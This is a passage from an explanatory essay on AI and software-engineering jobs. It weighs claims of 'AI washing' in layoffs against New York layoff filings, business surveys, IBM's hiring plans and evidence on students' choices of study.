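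Block, a payments company, and Cisco, which makes networking equipment, both cited AI as a reason for job cuts, according to Fortune. Snap, which runs Snapchat, did the same. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that Block and Snap were "AI washing" layoffs that were really due to financial restructuring. According to Summarised Essays' *Why AI Hasn't Replaced Software Engineers* (2026), they put the cuts at Intuit, which makes accounting software, in the same group, but Intuit itself denied that AI was the cause.

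Executives have a reason to attribute job cuts to AI. Investors may welcome a company that needs fewer people because of new technology, but they worry about one that hired too many or is short of money. In a survey cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, 59 percent of hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining cuts.

Companies give a different account to the state of New York. Employers must notify the state of large layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if AI or automation was a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor report that more than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year and none ticked the box. Companies probably underreport AI on the form, because ticking the box wins no praise from investors and might attract politicians' attention. They probably overstate AI's role in announcements. The notices also cover only large layoffs, and the hiring records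 suggest that AI mainly affects jobs that companies never fill.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which far more executives had cut staff because of what they expected AI to do than because of AI already in use. Those expectations did cause the cuts, so this is not AI washing, but the cuts do not show that AI can do the work. If the tools fall short, these companies will have to hire again.

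### What surveys can show

In the New York Fed's 2025 surveys of businesses in its region, which Liu and Webber summarise, very few firms had laid anyone off because of AI in the previous year, but more expected layoffs and reduced hiring to come. IBM, by contrast, plans to triple its number of entry-level jobs, including jobs for software developers, according to Fortune (2026). Its head of human resources argued that the companies that invest in beginners now will be the most successful in three to five years.

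Such plans deserve the same caution as layoff announcements. A company that sells AI services, as IBM does, benefits from looking confident about people working alongside AI, and tripling a small number of hires may add few jobs.

Surveys are much weaker evidence of what AI has done. An executive knows how many engineers the company hired last year but not how many it would have hired without AI. Developers face the same problem when they estimate how much time a tool saves them.

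In October 2026 the Israeli newspaper Globes published a survey of 2,900 technology workers, run by an online community for people in the industry. Their median monthly pay had reached 40,000 shekels, up 3 percent after inflation. But far fewer of the respondents were juniors than before, which could account for the whole rise.

Employers' behaviour can still affect the profession by influencing students' choices. The Dallas Fed's follow-up work on Texas universities suggests that the shift in job advertisements has hurt recent graduates and led current students to change what they study. If those students are turning away from computer science, the supply of new engineers will shrink, whether or not AI ends up doing the work employers expect of it.
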